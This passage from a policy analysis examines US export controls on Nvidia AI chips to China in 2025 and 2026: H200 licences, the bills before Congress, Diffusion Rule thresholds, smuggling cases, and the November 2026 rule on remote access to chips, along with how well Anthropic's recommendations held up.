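But the licences ran from December 2025 to May 2026, and the records mark them "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). China had received no H200s by April. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told the House that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Reluctance at BIS does not seem to explain the low exports. Three unnamed people told The Information that Kessler had pressed staff to approve the sales faster (*U.S.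 Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

The main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wanted Chinese companies to rely less on American technology. In August it allowed the first limited deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that each company had US permission to buy up to 100,000 chips, but that Beijing required them to keep most of the chips outside the mainland.

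Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November, Kress, who was briefly running the company after Huang resigned, announced that it had stopped shipping them, and gave no reason. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), about 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, while several big Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

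The sales figure and the Hong Kong figure are hard to reconcile. In its March 2025 filing, Anthropic valued 1,700 H100s at about $40 million, or about $23,500 each. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy only about 100,000 chips. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stored chips as sales, or the reported number of stored chips is too high.

Beijing's refusal of the imports weakens Lutnick's argument. Chinese companies wanted American chips, but their government could keep them from becoming dependent by turning the chips away. The refusal also means that Anthropic's warnings about what large-scale H20 or H200 sales would do for Chinese AI remain untested.

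### The bills before Congress

Congress may now put some of the controls into law by adding three bills to the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by October. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three measures. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed.

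The AI Overwatch Act deals most directly with chip sales. According to Faisal, it would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It also covers Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres. The Chip Security Act would require tracking of exported chips, and the MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines.

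The ban is narrower than what Anthropic requested in December 2025. It would write into law the administration's existing policy against selling Blackwell chips, but BIS could keep licensing the H200 unless Congress intervened each time.

Beijing denounced the measures in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The measures' chances of passing in Washington improved in November after reports that Huang had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent, according to lawmakers and advocates who spoke to Reuters (*Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026). Huang disputes that the person worked for China.

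A year earlier, Nvidia had successfully lobbied, with White House support, to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defence bill. If Congress passed the chip provisions this time, President Trump could stop them only by vetoing the whole bill. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggests that he may have to bargain.

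## Limits on other countries, smuggling and enforcement

In April 2025, Chinese companies could not legally buy H100s, but companies in Singapore could, and smugglers could then take the chips to China. To counter this smuggling, Anthropic asked in its April comment for a lower no-licence threshold, anti-smuggling agreements with Tier 2 governments, more money for BIS, and no pause in the Diffusion Rule.

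### The no-licence threshold

The threshold for Tier 2 buyers was 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. Anthropic valued an order of that size at about $40 million. It wanted a lower threshold but did not propose a figure, and suggested that the End-User Review Committee set it. The committee, made up of officials from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, already decides which foreign companies BIS restricts and which it validates.

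In its blog post of 30 April, Anthropic warned that people could "make multiple purchases just under this limit to avoid scrutiny". A single buyer could not have done so under the rule. In section 740.29, the Bureau of Industry and Security set the limit per calendar year and added together purchases from all sellers. The limit applied to the parent company that ultimately owned the chips, so its subsidiaries had to share it. There were further conditions:

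- The seller had to ship directly to the owner, without a distributor.
- The buyer had to certify that it had not used up its limit, and the seller had to send BIS a copy within 30 days of the shipment.
- The seller had to tell BIS in advance about any shipment with a TPP of 3.2 million or more, which is about 200 H100s.
- The buyer had to tell BIS when it reached the limit.

To place a second large order in the same year, a buyer would have had to lie in a document that went to BIS. Shell companies were the bigger weakness. If a smuggler set up several and hid their common owner, each could have used the full limit. The default allocation for an entire Tier 2 country was 790 million TPP, so the number of companies needed to match it was:

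790 ÷ 26.9 ≈ 29.4

Thirty shell companies could have obtained as many chips in one year as the allocation allowed over three, and ten companies could have done so over the full three years. Anthropic was right that these chips would not have counted against the allocation, because under section 742.6 BIS counted only the chips it had licensed.

Even two such companies would have had a combined limit of 53.8 million TPP a year, slightly more than the computing power of the 10,000 A100s that DeepSeek bought before the controls.

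Halving the threshold would only have doubled the number of companies a smuggler needed, from thirty to sixty. It would also have made more ordinary buyers wait for licences. BIS might have gained more by checking who owned a buyer before the chips left, since its copy of the certificate could arrive a month after they shipped. An official notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75* (2025), described the permitted quantities as "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models".

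### Agreements with other governments

Alongside the lower threshold, Anthropic proposed that a Tier 2 country with secure data centres could move to a better tier or receive more chips, for example by signing an anti-smuggling agreement with Washington. Countries at high risk of smuggling would need an agreement to have more than 50,000 American chips. They would have to act against smuggling and remote use of the chips by China, align their export controls with those of the United States, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.

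Much of this was already possible. BIS could double a country's allocation in return for security assurances, though its list of countries that had given them was empty when it published the rule. It could also seek assurances before validating a data-centre operator. Making the agreements compulsory would have mattered most for validated operators, because the country allocation did not limit them. From the second quarter of 2025, a single operator could have held about 60,000 H100s in one country.

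Anthropic did not say which countries were high-risk or who would decide. It also expressed the limit as a number of chips, whereas BIS had used computing power. A data centre with 50,000 GB200s, the newest Nvidia chip in Anthropic's comparison, would have the computing power of about 127,000 H100s. The limit would therefore have loosened with each new generation of chips.

### The evidence of smuggling

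Anthropic's best-known examples of smuggling are its weakest. Anthropic wrote that smugglers had evaded export controls by hiding processors in "prosthetic baby bumps" and packing them with live lobsters. The article it cites for the first example is about a woman who tried to get more than 200 Intel Alder Lake processors past customs. These chips are made for ordinary personal computers, and the AI chip controls did not cover them. The lobster case involved Nvidia graphics processors, but Anthropic did not say which model.

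On 1 May 2025, an Nvidia spokesperson replied that American firms should focus on innovation instead of telling "tall tales" about smuggling large, heavy and sensitive electronics in this way. This was a fair comment on the two anecdotes, since a server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms.

The reply did not deal with the larger cases in Anthropic's comment, which vary in quality. In one, smugglers sent 53,000 banned chips worth $12 million to China through a South Korean company:

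$12,000,000 ÷ 53,000 ≈ $226 per chip

That is about 1% of the price of an H100. The shipments also began in August 2020, more than two years before the United States restricted AI chips, so they almost certainly contained a different kind of chip.

The Singapore case is stronger. Prosecutors there alleged a fraud involving $390 million of servers. At Anthropic's price, that sum would buy at most 16,600 H100s, nearly ten times the no-licence threshold. But the charges were for misleading the suppliers about where the servers would end up, and the link to DeepSeek came from press reports. Clark nevertheless told Congress in September 2025 that this was one of several "documented operations".

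Better evidence appeared later. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they had about as much computing power as 930,000 H20s, close to the number that Nvidia legally shipped to China that year. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. A Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty.

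On 3 December 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had publicly acknowledged the smuggling, which he had long denied.

Huang also said he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer based in Singapore, was diverting chips to China. He therefore knew about the investigation before Nvidia accused Anthropic of telling tall tales. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

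Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang maintained Nvidia had complied with the export controls. Both statements can be true, because a seller can obey the rules while a later owner breaks them. In 2024 a Singaporean company with no Chinese parent did not need a US licence to buy Nvidia's best chips. Under the Diffusion Rule, it would have needed one to buy more than about 1,700 H100s a year, unless BIS had validated the company. The Megaspeed case therefore supports Anthropic's argument for licences in third countries more than its argument for a lower threshold.

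### Stockpiling and the end of the Diffusion Rule

Anthropic argued that a pause in the rule would lead to stockpiling. It pointed out that China's imports of chipmaking machines rose 46% in 2023, to $27.4 billion, and that Chinese companies rushed to order H20s before the United States restricted them. Anthropic presented these purchases as part of a history of evading export controls. They were legal at the time, but they do show that buyers hurry when they expect a restriction.

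Chinese companies already needed a licence to obtain the chips covered by the Diffusion Rule anywhere in the world, so they could stockpile them only through intermediaries or smugglers. Anthropic said that "aggressive stockpiling" was under way but gave no figure or source.

The administration did more than pause the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace it, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts that industry and allied governments had protested against the rule.

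The replacement took much longer. BIS had said it planned a "more streamlined framework" for exporting AI technology securely. It sent a rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but had withdrawn it by 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

The Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations but was not enforced. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether the May press release was a rule. If it was, the Commerce Department should have submitted it to Congress, which could have voted to overturn it. The GAO issued its decision in May 2026. The dispute was unlikely to revive the Diffusion Rule, because overturning the press release would have required President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress.

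The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026. It also removed the licence requirement for model weights, which Anthropic had wanted to keep. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS retained an exception for companies that make or develop chips and its worldwide authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

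The same document restored part of what Anthropic had asked for. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. All five had been in Tier 2. Companies headquartered in the United States can still receive chips there without a licence if the exporter reports the shipments.

Anthropic wanted to reward governments that cooperated. The Bureau of Industry and Security instead threatens penalties, such as import restrictions and tighter limits on chips, against governments that tolerate evasion.

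### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer does not have to smuggle chips if it can rent them over the internet. BIS decided in 2009 and again in 2014 that its export controls did not cover cloud computing, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent H100s to a Chinese company that was not allowed to buy them.

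The Diffusion Rule would have closed part of this gap by requiring Tier 1 buyers to promise not to rent out their chips to companies from other tiers for training the most powerful unpublished models. Chhabra raised the problem in the Senate in December 2025. A year later, Senator Tim Scott said at Huang's hearing that Chinese developers were reportedly making remote use of American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

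The November 2026 rule deals with the gap directly. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The requirement can also apply to chips already abroad if their owner starts using them for this purpose. Morrison Foerster reports that data centres already providing that much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, or until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops and social media companies.

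The limit is fairly strict for training. In three months at 40% of their peak speed, 760 H100s would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a fortieth of the 10²⁶-operation threshold for the Diffusion Rule's controls on model weights.

But the limit applies to each data centre, or each group of linked data centres, so a Chinese developer could rent smaller amounts from several unconnected ones. This would be a poor way to train a single large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. It would work much better for inference, since separate data centres can answer different users.

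### Money for BIS

In April Anthropic asked for more enforcement funding without naming a sum. In September Clark endorsed $303 million for BIS for the 2026 financial year, the amount President Trump had requested and the House Appropriations Committee had proposed. That was 59% more than the $191 million BIS had received the year before. Congress settled on about $235 million, an increase of 23%.

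Even the full request was less than the value of the servers in the Singapore case. But Anthropic gave few details about what BIS lacked, and called for a thorough assessment of the agency's enforcement capabilities.

More money would not have closed some of the gaps, because the administration had chosen to leave them open. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions on listed foreign companies to their affiliates, which would have made it harder for those companies to buy through subsidiaries. BIS suspended the measure in November, during a trade truce with China. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027.

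The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the remote-access rule and directed its release, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A larger BIS budget could pay for more staff to check buyers' certificates and inspect data centres, but those staff could enforce only the rules that the administration kept in force.
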